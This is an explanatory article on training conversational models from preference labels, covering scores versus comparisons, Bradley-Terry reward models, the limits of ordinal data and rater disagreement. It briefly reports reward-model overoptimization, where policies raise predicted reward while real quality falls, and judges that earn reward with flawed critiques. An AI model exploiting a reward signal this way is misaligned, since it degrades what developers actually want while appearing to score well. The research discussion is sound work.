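# Training a conversational model on numeric preference scores for candidate answers

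## Numeric preference labels and where they enter training

Preference training is the stage at which developers use judgments of a conversational language model's answers to change how it answers. By then the model has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text, and usually to follow instructions, but it has had little direct training on which of two acceptable replies people would prefer. So developers show its answers to a rater, record the judgment, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer that was rated well. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgment can be a choice between two answers or a number, such as 4 out of 5.

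Each training example starts with a prompt and several candidate answers, ideally from the model being trained or a closely related one. A rater, either a person or a language model with written instructions (a judge model), reads the answers and records a label. Training then uses many thousands of these labels to update the model. Lambert (2026) justifies this approach in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by arguing that nobody can write human preferences down as a formula, and that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. An answer can win a comparison without being correct, as long as the rater prefers it to the other candidates.

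### Four label formats

A *score* is a number on a fixed scale given to one candidate answer. On Lambert's sample scale, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. A rater can score an answer without seeing any others.

A *graded comparison* is a label on a pair of answers. The rater marks which answer is better and by how much (the preference strength), for instance on a scale of "A much better", "A better", "tie", "B better", "B much better", which the software stores as 1 to 5. A scale with an even number of steps has no middle, so the rater has to favor one answer. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, describes an alternative, a slider from Wilde and colleagues that runs from −1 to 1, where distance from zero stands for strength. It also describes DistQ, in which the rater first picks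 which of two comparisons is easier to judge and then judges only that one.

A *pairwise choice* records only which of two responses the rater preferred. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how crowdworkers in the team's earlier work saw a prompt with two responses and marked the more helpful or more harmless one, depending on the task. Some teams also allow "equally good", as OpenAI did for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions using a web browser.

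A *ranking* puts all the candidate answers to a prompt in order, with or without ties. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used rankings of four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers yield 36 pairs.

Scores and graded comparisons are easy to confuse because both are stored as one small integer. A score of 4 rates a single answer as "good". On the five-step comparison scale, a 4 means that B is better than A, while on an eight-step scale it means that A is better by the smallest available margin. Swapping the two answers on the screen changes a consistent rater's 4 on the five-step scale to a 2, but doesn't change either answer's score. Anyone who inherits a dataset with a "rating" column has to find out which of these it holds before choosing a loss function.

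The formats also differ in how much work they require. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), a study of people judging how relevant documents are to a search, notes that scoring $n$ documents takes about $n$ judgments, while comparing every pair takes on the order of $n^2$. It also cites an experiment by Carterette and colleagues in which trained judges took 40% less time to make a comparison than to assign a score. At that rate, the six comparisons among four answers take slightly less time than four scores, but the 36 comparisons among nine answers take well over twice as long as nine scores. The 40% figure comes from judging search results, so it is at best a rough guide for chat answers.

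### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a model produces four candidate answers. Answer A gives the right time and a useful warning to cool the rice quickly. B gives the right time but omits the warning. C includes both, but they are hard to find in its four paragraphs. D wrongly gives the time as a month. A rater scores them 5, 4, 4 and 1.

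A ranks first on these scores, B and C tie for second, and D ranks last. The four answers form six pairs.

| Pair | Scores | Difference | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5, 4 | 1 | A |
| A and C | 5, 4 | 1 | A |
| A and D | 5, 1 | 4 | A |
| B and C | 4, 4 | 0 | none |
| B and D | 4, 1 | 3 | B |
| C and D | 4, 1 | 3 | C |

Five of the six pairs have a winner. The original scores can't be recovered from the ranking or the winners, since scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 would have produced the same ranking and the same five winners. No rater made the graded comparisons that the "difference" column seems to show. Someone who saw B and C side by side might well have picked one, even though their scores are equal.

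Some recipes use only some of the decisive pairs. Lambert describes a simple one, used for the UltraFeedback dataset, that pairs the highest-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one. In this example, that gives a single pair, with A as the winner and B, C or D as the loser. The random choice determines whether the model learns from a loser that scored just below A or one that scored far below it.

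### From labels to a trained model

The classic pipeline has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing text. Then they train a reward model on the preference labels. Finally, they use the reward model to train the conversational model.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, started from a fine-tuned language model, added a small layer that outputs a single value, and trained the whole model to give the higher value to the summary people preferred. A reward model is useful because it can score any answer, including those nobody has read, while raters can label only a small number.

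The model under training goes by the name of *policy* at this stage. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. The policy generates answers, the reward model puts a number on each, and the learning algorithm makes answers with a high reward more probable. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the *reference model*, stays alongside as an anchor. The quantity that the policy learns to maximize is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from that anchor:

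$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log h(x,y), \qquad h(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give answer A. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.23 from the answer's reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. Researchers call this the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty because the log ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence between the two models.

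*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason is supported by an experiment in which the team trained policies with different penalties against an earlier reward model and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, even though their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

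A developer can also use a reward model to improve answers without updating the policy, by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the *WebGPT* experiments, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the original model's 58% of the time. Picking the top answer depends only on the order of the rewards, while reinforcement learning generally also depends on their size.

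### The Bradley-Terry model

Something has to connect a label of the form "A beat B" to a pair of numbers, and in most reward models that something is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the reward, gives the usual form:

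$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the probability that a rater prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about $1/1.37 = 0.73$, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick it. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the summarization team shifted their rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

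The size of a reward difference therefore reflects how often raters prefer the better answer, even when the labels don't record the strength of each preference. If raters split 73 to 27 over pairs of a certain kind, a reward model that fits them well will score the preferred answer about 1 higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, reports a test of this on comparisons that the reward model had not seen. With helpfulness data alone, the actual win rates followed the formula very closely. With a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model was slightly underconfident.

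Putting the rater's scores straight into the formula is a mistake unless someone has checked the units. A and B differ by one point on a 1-to-5 scale, which the formula would convert into a prediction that 73% of people prefer A. It would convert the four points between A and D into 98%. The ratings alone don't justify either figure, because whoever wrote the rating instructions chose that scale's steps, and they need not match the steps of the reward scale, which the formula fixes.

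The formula has no separate outcome for a tie, either. *WebGPT* counts each tie as half a win for each side during training, which pulls the two rewards together. Other teams leave ties out. The first method would train the reward model to score B and C equally, while the second would give it no training signal from that pair.

### Where the number can go

A pairwise choice identifies only a winner and a loser. A score or a graded comparison also provides a number, which can enter training in three places.

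One use of the scores is as targets for the reward model. In the simplest version, the reward model learns to output 5 for A, 4 for B and C, and 1 for D, and the rest of the pipeline is unchanged. A trainer who prefers to keep using pairs can use the scores to set how far apart the two answers' rewards should be.

The score can also become a term in the policy's own loss, without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs by raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the reference model. Ordinary DPO treats "A over B" and "A over D" identically. A trainer who has scores can change the loss so that it gives the gap of 4 more weight than the gap of 1, or requires a wider separation for the larger gap.

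The score can also go into the model's input as text. The developer writes it next to the prompt, such as "quality: 5", and trains the model to produce the answer that received that score. All four answers can be used, including D with its score of 1. After deployment, the developer writes 5 there, hoping the model has learned what answers rated 5 tend to be like. This method needs neither a reward model nor pairs of answers.

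### Early practice: collect the strength, keep the direction

For many early assistants, the number was dropped before it reached any of these points in training. Crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, on an eight-point scale according to Lambert. The team discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. Roughly 160,000 comparisons went into the datasets this way. If a rater had given "A over B" the weakest mark, the team would have discarded that pair, and "A over D" would have counted the same as any other remaining pair, however strong the rater's preference.

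Lambert still describes reducing preference labels to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only a winner and a loser, which probably explains much of this. Llama 2's reward model loss also included a margin that grew with preference strength. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

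## What a score records and what it loses

### What scores add to a ranking

Four answers on a five-level scale can receive $5^4 = 625$ different sets of scores. A ranking of the same four answers, with ties allowed, has only 75 possible outcomes. The rice answers' scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1 give the same ranking as nine other sets, including 5, 2, 2 and 1, because the three tiers can be any three of the five levels. A developer who sees only the ranking can't tell whether B and C were good answers with a small fault or hardly better than D, which could give someone food poisoning.

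If all outcomes are equally likely, the 625 possible sets of scores can hold about 9.3 bits and the 75 possible rankings with ties about 6.2, so scores can hold roughly three more bits per prompt. That advantage disappears as the number of answers grows. Eight answers have 390,625 possible sets of scores but 545,835 possible rankings with ties, because five levels can't give eight answers eight different scores.

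These figures count what a rater could write down, but how much of it is meaningful depends on the noise in the scores. If the rater who gave B a 4 today might as easily give it a 3 tomorrow, the developer learns nothing about the answers from the difference between 5, 4, 4, 1 and 5, 3, 4, 1.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, includes a rough measurement of this. It uses HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several raters compare each pair of answers, mark how strongly they prefer one, and write down their reasons. The team trained a simple classifier to predict the majority's choice from one rater's labels. The rater's own choice carried most of the usable information, and the preference strength and written reasons added only a little. But the classifier only had to predict which answer the majority preferred, so the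 test could hardly measure anything else the labels recorded.

### Why the order within each prompt is not enough

The strength of a preference matters when improving a model's answers to one prompt makes its answers to another worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer who has preferences over whole models and must pick one from a feasible set, meaning the models that training could produce. The data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked in each pair. Their impossibility theorem is that no algorithm working from such data can return the developer's favorite feasible model for every feasible set and every possible preference, however many pairs it gets.

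The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, Model 2 gives the better answer to the second, and they are identical everywhere else. A developer who cares more about the first prompt prefers Model 1, while one who cares more about the second prefers Model 2. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they label every pair identically. An algorithm given the same data returns the same model, so one developer gets the model they like less. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the developers would label those identically too.

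Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one, and Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, so Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But they value the medical correction at 100 and each of the other two wins at 0.2, which puts Model A ahead by 100 to 0.4 in total value.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but doesn't estimate how often training on comparisons picks the wrong model in practice. It also depends on a trade-off between doing well on some prompts and doing well on others. If training could produce a model that gave the best available answer to every prompt, the ranking of answers to each prompt would be enough to identify that model.

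There is some evidence that trade-offs occur. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A higher DPO loss means the model has become worse at separating the better answer from the worse one. Its own reply to the prompt may not have become worse, so the figure is suggestive at best.

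### Can choice frequencies stand in for strength?

One objection is that reward models recover the strength of a preference from plain choices, using the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem assumes that labels follow mechanically from a fixed preference, but real raters vary. The Bradley-Terry model converts the share of raters who choose an answer into a difference in reward.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for all prompts and answers. Reward is therefore measured in units of the scatter among raters, so a large difference in reward between two answers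 means that nearly all raters choose the same one.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that how consistently people choose one answer over another doesn't show how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both preferences are close to 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns them about the same reward difference. Their argument seems right, and collecting more choices wouldn't change this result.

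Their other, weaker reply is that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair, which leaves no frequency to observe. Sun and colleagues describe the same scarcity. Reward-model training typically has half as many comparisons as answers, whereas 130 models on a public leaderboard took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. But a reward model predicts the reward from features of the text instead of estimating each answer separately. It can therefore learn from thousands of similar pairs that people nearly always choose corrected spelling, though it still learns only how consistently they choose.

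Sun and colleagues also take the opposite position, arguing that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order of the true rewards is good enough. That is correct for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but not for choosing between models, as the medical example shows. Suppose the worse answer to each prompt is worth 0, and a transformation leaves 0 unchanged but turns 0.2 into 0.9 and 100 into 1. Every answer keeps its place in the order, but Model B now leads by 1.8 to 1.

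### Comparing across prompts

The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in that restriction and argue for comparing answers to different prompts as well. For example, a rater might judge whether an answer about rice is better than an answer about medication.

Such a judgment partly measures something irrelevant. Whitfill and Slocum prove in their appendix that two reward functions represent the same preference over models exactly when

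$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\,r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

The factor $a$ is the same for all prompts, but the constant $b(x)$ can differ between prompts. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to the medication prompt could therefore reverse the rater's verdict without changing which model is best.

Comparing improvements avoids this problem. Someone can ask the developer, "Would you rather correct the medical error or the spelling mistake?" Each improvement is a difference between two answers to one prompt, so the constants cancel. In the two-prompt proof, the developer's answer to this question alone determines which model to choose. In the three-prompt example, the developer also has to judge whether the medical correction outweighs both smaller improvements together, which amounts to comparing the two models. In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum had labelers make this kind of judgment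 about models that differed on only three prompts.

So comparisons can supply what is missing, provided people compare bundles of improvements, but this is difficult in practice. The number of possible bundles grows very quickly with the number of prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two full models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

The two developers in the proof agree about everything within each prompt, including choices between gambles, such as whether to take a middling answer for certain or a fifty-fifty chance of the best or the worst. These choices reveal the relative sizes of the gaps among the answers to one prompt. Even perfect knowledge of those gaps wouldn't distinguish the developers, because the data lack a unit that means the same thing on every prompt. Numeric scores don't provide that unit if the rater gives the best answer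 in each batch a 5 and the worst a 1.

### Why a 1-to-5 scale is still ordinal

Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary scores as cardinal data, even though these look more promising because each level has a written description that stays the same from prompt to prompt. They argue that a score of 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than a 5.

That argument's requirement is stricter than necessary. The ratio between two scores never matters, because a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt. But equal differences must have equal value, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5 on every prompt. Typical rating instructions don't ensure this, so the argument's conclusion still holds.

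Suppose a rater scores the dangerous medical answer 1 and the corrected one 5, while each spelling correction raises a score from 4 to 5. With one medical prompt and two spelling prompts, Model A gains 4 points and Model B gains 2, so the scores favor the right model. With five spelling prompts, Model B gains 5 points and comes out ahead, although by the values in the original example Model A should still lead by 100 to 1. The scale can't record a gain of more than 4 points, so ordinary scores alone are not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

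Averages have the same problem. Suppose two raters give one answer a 1 and a 5, and another answer a 2 and a 3. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If we replace the numbers 1 to 5 with 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the levels stay in the same order, but the means become 5 and 7, so the second answer now has the higher mean. If only the order of the levels has meaning, neither result is more correct. The survey of complex feedback classifies ratings as "cardinal feedback" because they capture magnitude. That describes how training methods use the numbers better than what raters know how to supply.

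Unlike separate rankings, ordinal scores let a developer collect every answer that raters marked "incorrect or unhelpful", whatever the prompt, and deal with those first. This depends on raters applying the levels in a similar way, which often needs checking. To get a cardinal label, Whitfill and Slocum ask people how much they would pay for an improvement, since a dollar is the same unit on every prompt.

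### The order of answers with the same score

Answer B omits the cooling warning and answer C makes it easy to miss, but both scored 4, so the scores don't show which one a rater would choose.

On a five-level scale, ties are unavoidable once there are six answers, and they are common well before that. If raters used all five levels equally often and independently, one pair in five would tie. In practice, raters tend to favor some levels, which makes ties more common. If the shares of scores from 1 to 5 were 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 20%, about 30% of pairs would tie, or nearly two of the six pairs among four answers. Ties are also likely when the developer most needs to know which answer is best, such as when a well-trained model produces four answers that all deserve a 4 or a 5.

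A reward model trained on the scores will still output slightly different numbers for B and C. The difference will come from scores on other answers, perhaps from a tendency for longer answers to score higher, and not from anyone's judgment of this pair.

Asking raters to compare only the tied answers, in pairs, would break the ties with the least extra work. In the rice example, it would take one extra judgment. Ranking all four answers would also settle the order of B and C, but it would not record how far apart C and D are. A finer scale, such as 1 to 10, would break some ties too, though some of the added detail may be noise.

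### Several qualities in one number

B and C earned the same score for different reasons, and the developer may care about one of those reasons more than the other. Suppose the rater had scored three qualities separately:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.3 |

The means are identical, and rounding gives both answers a 4. A developer building a voice assistant would want B, while one writing food-safety material would want C. Either could choose new weights and recalculate from the separate scores, but with only the 4s they would have to go back to the raters. The survey calls separate scores like these multi-aspect ratings and lists HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback among the datasets that have them. According to the survey, training pipelines often combine the scores into a single reward, which hides the trade-off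 between qualities such as helpfulness and factuality.

*RLBFF* (2025) splits the judgment differently, into yes-or-no verdicts on named principles, so each label identifies the quality being judged. For comparison, the paper also includes a version with one fixed principle, "helpfulness", and a yes or no based on three raters' judgments. That version is close to an ordinary score with only two levels.

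Scoring several qualities doesn't automatically produce a better reward model than using a single score. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) added training labels that sorted answers into three coarse quality classes. They derived the labels either from the single score given by an existing reward model, Skywork, or from a weighted sum of the scores a DeepSeek judge model gave on several qualities. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Using comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, accuracy was 82.1% with the Skywork labels, and 78.4% and 80.4% with labels from two versions of DeepSeek. Using HelpSteer3, it was 82.7% with the Skywork labels, and 79.9% and 83.8% with the DeepSeek labels.

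The separate scores brought no consistent benefit here. The test was not clean, because different models supplied the labels and the weighted sum merged the qualities before training began. Still, the result suggests that the choice of judge can matter as much as the number of qualities it scores.

### The reason for a score and the place of the fault

D got a 1 because of one phrase, "a month". The rest of the answer may be clear, polite and correct, but the score applies to all of it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form of reinforcement learning that gives every word of an answer the same credit or blame. An update based on D's low score therefore makes the harmless sentences less likely along with the wrong one. With enough data, training can isolate the error, because the harmless sentences also appear in good answers.

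A written comment such as "cooked rice does not keep for a month" identifies the fault. An edited version of the answer also contains the correction. For reasoning problems, a rater can mark each step, which records where the fault is but doesn't explain it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) contrasts long written feedback with scalar rewards and pairwise preferences, which hold much less information.

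Reasons also help to explain the size of a score. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* used HelpSteer3 to test whether a rater's written reasoning predicts how strongly that rater preferred one answer, once we know which answer they preferred. The text supplied about 0.89 bits of information about the strength, and shuffling the texts among raters reduced this to roughly zero. The comments were therefore quite informative about preference strength, although they barely helped to predict the majority's choice.

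Wang and colleagues studied how much written reasons help when training a judge model that writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge only for naming the right answer. A guess between two options is right half the time, so the judge can often earn the reward even when its critiques are worthless. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judges' critiques with human-written ones from HelpSteer3. Among the results they report, a specialized 7-billion-parameter judge combined a correct choice with a flawed critique 44% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Because the method measures similarity to the human critique, some of the critiques counted as flawed may have been sound.

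Their remedy is an extra reward for a good critique. A judge that names the wrong answer gets 0. One that names the right answer gets 1, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique match the human critique closely enough. On HelpSteer3, the 7-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 73.8% of the time when trained with the bonus and 71.3% without it. The bonus improved results on all seven test sets, though by only 0.4 percentage points on LitBench. The seven results average 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the individual results it reports.

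The team then used both judges to train conversational models. The model trained with the critique-based judge won 52% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, lost 39%, and tied the rest, averaged over four language models acting as evaluators. The critiques could also guide revisions, whereas a score alone doesn't show what to fix. When a stronger model rewrote answers guided only by the judge's comments, 87.2% of the resulting programs passed a coding benchmark, compared with 82.3% when the comments came from the judge trained without the bonus.

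Human critiques are expensive, so most datasets have few of them. Adding the bonus only to the examples that had critiques gave worse results than ignoring the critiques. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting rewards, since the same quality of judgment earned more on one part of the data than on the other. They therefore trained a separate model on the human critiques to predict the bonus for the remaining examples, and updated it as the judge changed. The results were close to those with human critiques for every example. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses the same shortage, using critiques for a small part of the data and plain choices for the rest.

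Wang and colleagues found that conventional reward models, which output only a number, still did better among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best of them averaged 68.7% over the same seven test sets, more than five points above the critique-trained judge. The order reversed for larger models, where a critique-trained judge with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0% and a conventional reward model with 70 billion averaged 71.8%. These models also differ in their starting points and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

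In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge that explains its choices and a conventional reward model on the same pairs. The judge was more accurate on creative writing (72.4% against 69.4%) but showed no significant advantage on mathematics (85.0% against 84.8%) or code (70.1% against 69.4%). The judge generated the explanations itself, and raters supplied only their choices. The gain on creative writing therefore shows that plain labels can be put to better use, but it isn't evidence for collecting written reasons from people.

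### Disagreement between raters

If three raters all give an answer a 3, its mean score is the same as if they had given it 1, 3 and 5. In the first case, everyone finds the answer mediocre. In the second, one rater finds it excellent and another finds it useless, perhaps because one wanted a thorough explanation and the other wanted only a number. The two cases look identical in a dataset that stores only the mean.

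Plain choices between answers also lose information about how strongly raters feel. If 60 raters in 100 prefer one answer, the Bradley-Terry model turns that into a reward difference of about 0.4. The same split could come from people who could hardly tell the answers apart, or from two groups with strong and opposite views. Taking the majority vote loses even the split. Fang and colleagues describe training on the share of votes instead (a soft label), and point out that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving the two rewards closer together.

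They therefore use a model with two outputs for each answer, a mean $r$ and a spread $s$. If raters' opinions of each answer follow a normal distribution, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means 1 apart and a spread of 1 for each answer, this gives 76%. With means 2 apart and spreads of 2, it also gives 76%. Doubling every mean and every spread changes none of the predictions, so no number of comparisons can fix their common scale. They can't fix the zero point either.

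A three-level score for individual answers, though only ordinal, can reveal both the mean and the spread of an answer's ratings, which plain comparisons cannot. Suppose the underlying ratings are normally distributed, and raters report whether an answer is better than "bad" (above 2.5) and whether it is "good" (above 3.5). If 84% place an answer above the first threshold and 16% above the second, its mean must be 3 and its standard deviation about 0.5. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is about 2. The two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the two unknowns.

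The results for models trained with and without these extra labels are mixed. The table shows the accuracy Fang and colleagues report for reward models with 3 billion parameters on RewardBench and a second benchmark, PPE-P.

| Training method | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
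| Bradley-Terry, share of votes | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, comparisons only | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, Skywork labels added | 82.1% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| Mean and spread, DeepSeek-Flash labels added | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Training on vote shares instead of the majority vote improved three of the four results but lowered the other by four percentage points. Adding a spread without the extra labels gave no clear improvement over Bradley-Terry, as expected from the mathematics. The extra labels raised accuracy on RewardBench considerably, but on PPE-P with MultiPref data, both versions did worse than plain Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares.

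Even the large gains are weak evidence about human disagreement, because the additional labels came from other models, not from raters. The Bradley-Terry models in the comparison didn't receive these labels in any form, so some or all of the improvement may come from the extra supervision by a capable model. A fairer test would give the same labels to a model that predicts only a mean.

A mean and a spread don't always describe the ratings well. Suppose five raters give an answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, and another five give an answer 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Both sets have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.2. In the first, one person loves an answer that the others find mediocre. In the second, most people find the answer acceptable and one thinks it is terrible, possibly because that person noticed an error. The spread alone is even less informative. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human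 Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that a yes-or-no label has the same variance whether 20% or 80% of raters say yes.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines datasets with repeated human judgments, including one drawn from HelpSteer2, and finds that ratings often fall into clusters or opposite camps instead of varying slightly around a mean. The safest course is to store every rating separately, because reconstructing the disagreement later is unlikely to work well. In the survey's HelpSteer3 analysis, a simple model given only the text of the two answers explained about 10% of the variation in disagreement, and under 2% within the code and general subsets.

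Individual ratings also allow a developer to decide how much a strong objection should count. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, replace the mean with a value that gives more weight to low ratings:

$$V_\beta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta R_i}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is the rating from person $i$ and a larger $\beta$ means more caution. With $\beta = 1$, ratings of 3, 3 and 3 give a value of 3, while 1, 3 and 5 give about 1.96. The two sets of five ratings come out at 2.58 and 2.29, so the answer that one person found terrible ranks lower. DARC uses this value to choose among finished answers when the model is already in use, and leaves the model's training unchanged. Because new answers seldom have several human ratings, Zou and colleagues usually have to estimate the disagreement from how a reward model's output varies under small perturbations.

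## Collecting, checking and combining the labels

Anyone who collects labels from people has to decide whether raters score single answers or compare pairs, how many levels the scale has, what each level means, and whether to allow ties. They also have to decide how many raters judge each item, how to measure agreement between raters, and how to combine the ratings into one label. Two NVIDIA papers document all these decisions for one set of answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how raters scored the answers, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how raters compared them.

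### Designing the scale

Scores let a developer apply a fixed standard, such as removing every answer below 3, while comparisons are better at separating answers of similar quality. NVIDIA collected both by having raters read a prompt with two answers, score each answer, and then mark which was better and by how much. Most of the work is probably reading, so adding the comparison takes little extra effort.

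The scores cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on five levels that the dataset stores as 0 to 4. Only the first three measure quality. A 4 for verbosity means the answer is long and wordy, so adding up the five scores would reward padding.

Adding levels to the rating scale usually helps less than adding raters. Suppose one rater's scores scatter around an answer's true quality with a standard deviation of 0.8. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error of about 0.29, which brings the total to 0.85. Half-point steps would reduce the total to 0.81. Averaging whole-number scores from three raters would reduce it to 0.49 if their errors are independent.

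Each level also needs a description that raters can apply. In the *HelpSteer2* guidelines, a helpfulness score of 4 means the answer does exactly what the prompt asked, 3 means it leaves some room for improvement, 2 means it partly misses the user's goal, 1 means it is barely usable, and 0 means it is useless. Examples settle cases the descriptions leave open. One prompt in the guidelines asks for a yes or no on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence with the same content gets a 3, although both get a 4 for correctness. Without that example, many raters would probably score the two answers equally.

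When raters compare answers, "slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of taste. They are not allowed to use it if the answers differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. "Better" covers, among other cases, a clear difference where the worse answer is still acceptable. "Much better" applies when, for example, only one answer is correct. If the answers have different strengths, raters put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

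On the rice question, answer A is clearly "much better" than D, but B and C are harder to rank. The guidelines put correctness above readability and treat incompleteness as a fault of correctness, so a rater who considers the cooling warning necessary should prefer C, even though C is harder to read. Raters can still disagree about whether B's lack of a warning is a fault, and one who considers the warning optional should prefer B.

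Raters couldn't mark the two answers as equally good, because NVIDIA wanted them to look for small differences rather than avoid choosing. If everything else was equal, they were to choose the shorter answer, which builds a preference for brevity into the labels. They could decline to choose only by selecting "neither response is valid", an option for pairs so bad that choosing the better answer was pointless. The annotation form codes this option as −100, and the team removed those ratings before averaging. Anyone who copies the design has to do the same, because a single −100 would outweigh all the other ratings of the pair.

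### Several raters and a measure of agreement

At least three people scored each answer in HelpSteer2. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2, two more people scored the answer, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per answer. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt one after the other, because early trials suggested that this made the scores better calibrated.

The share of identical scores is a poor measure of agreement, since raters who give nearly everything a 4 will match most of the time without judging anything. Wang, Dong and colleagues use quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

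$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

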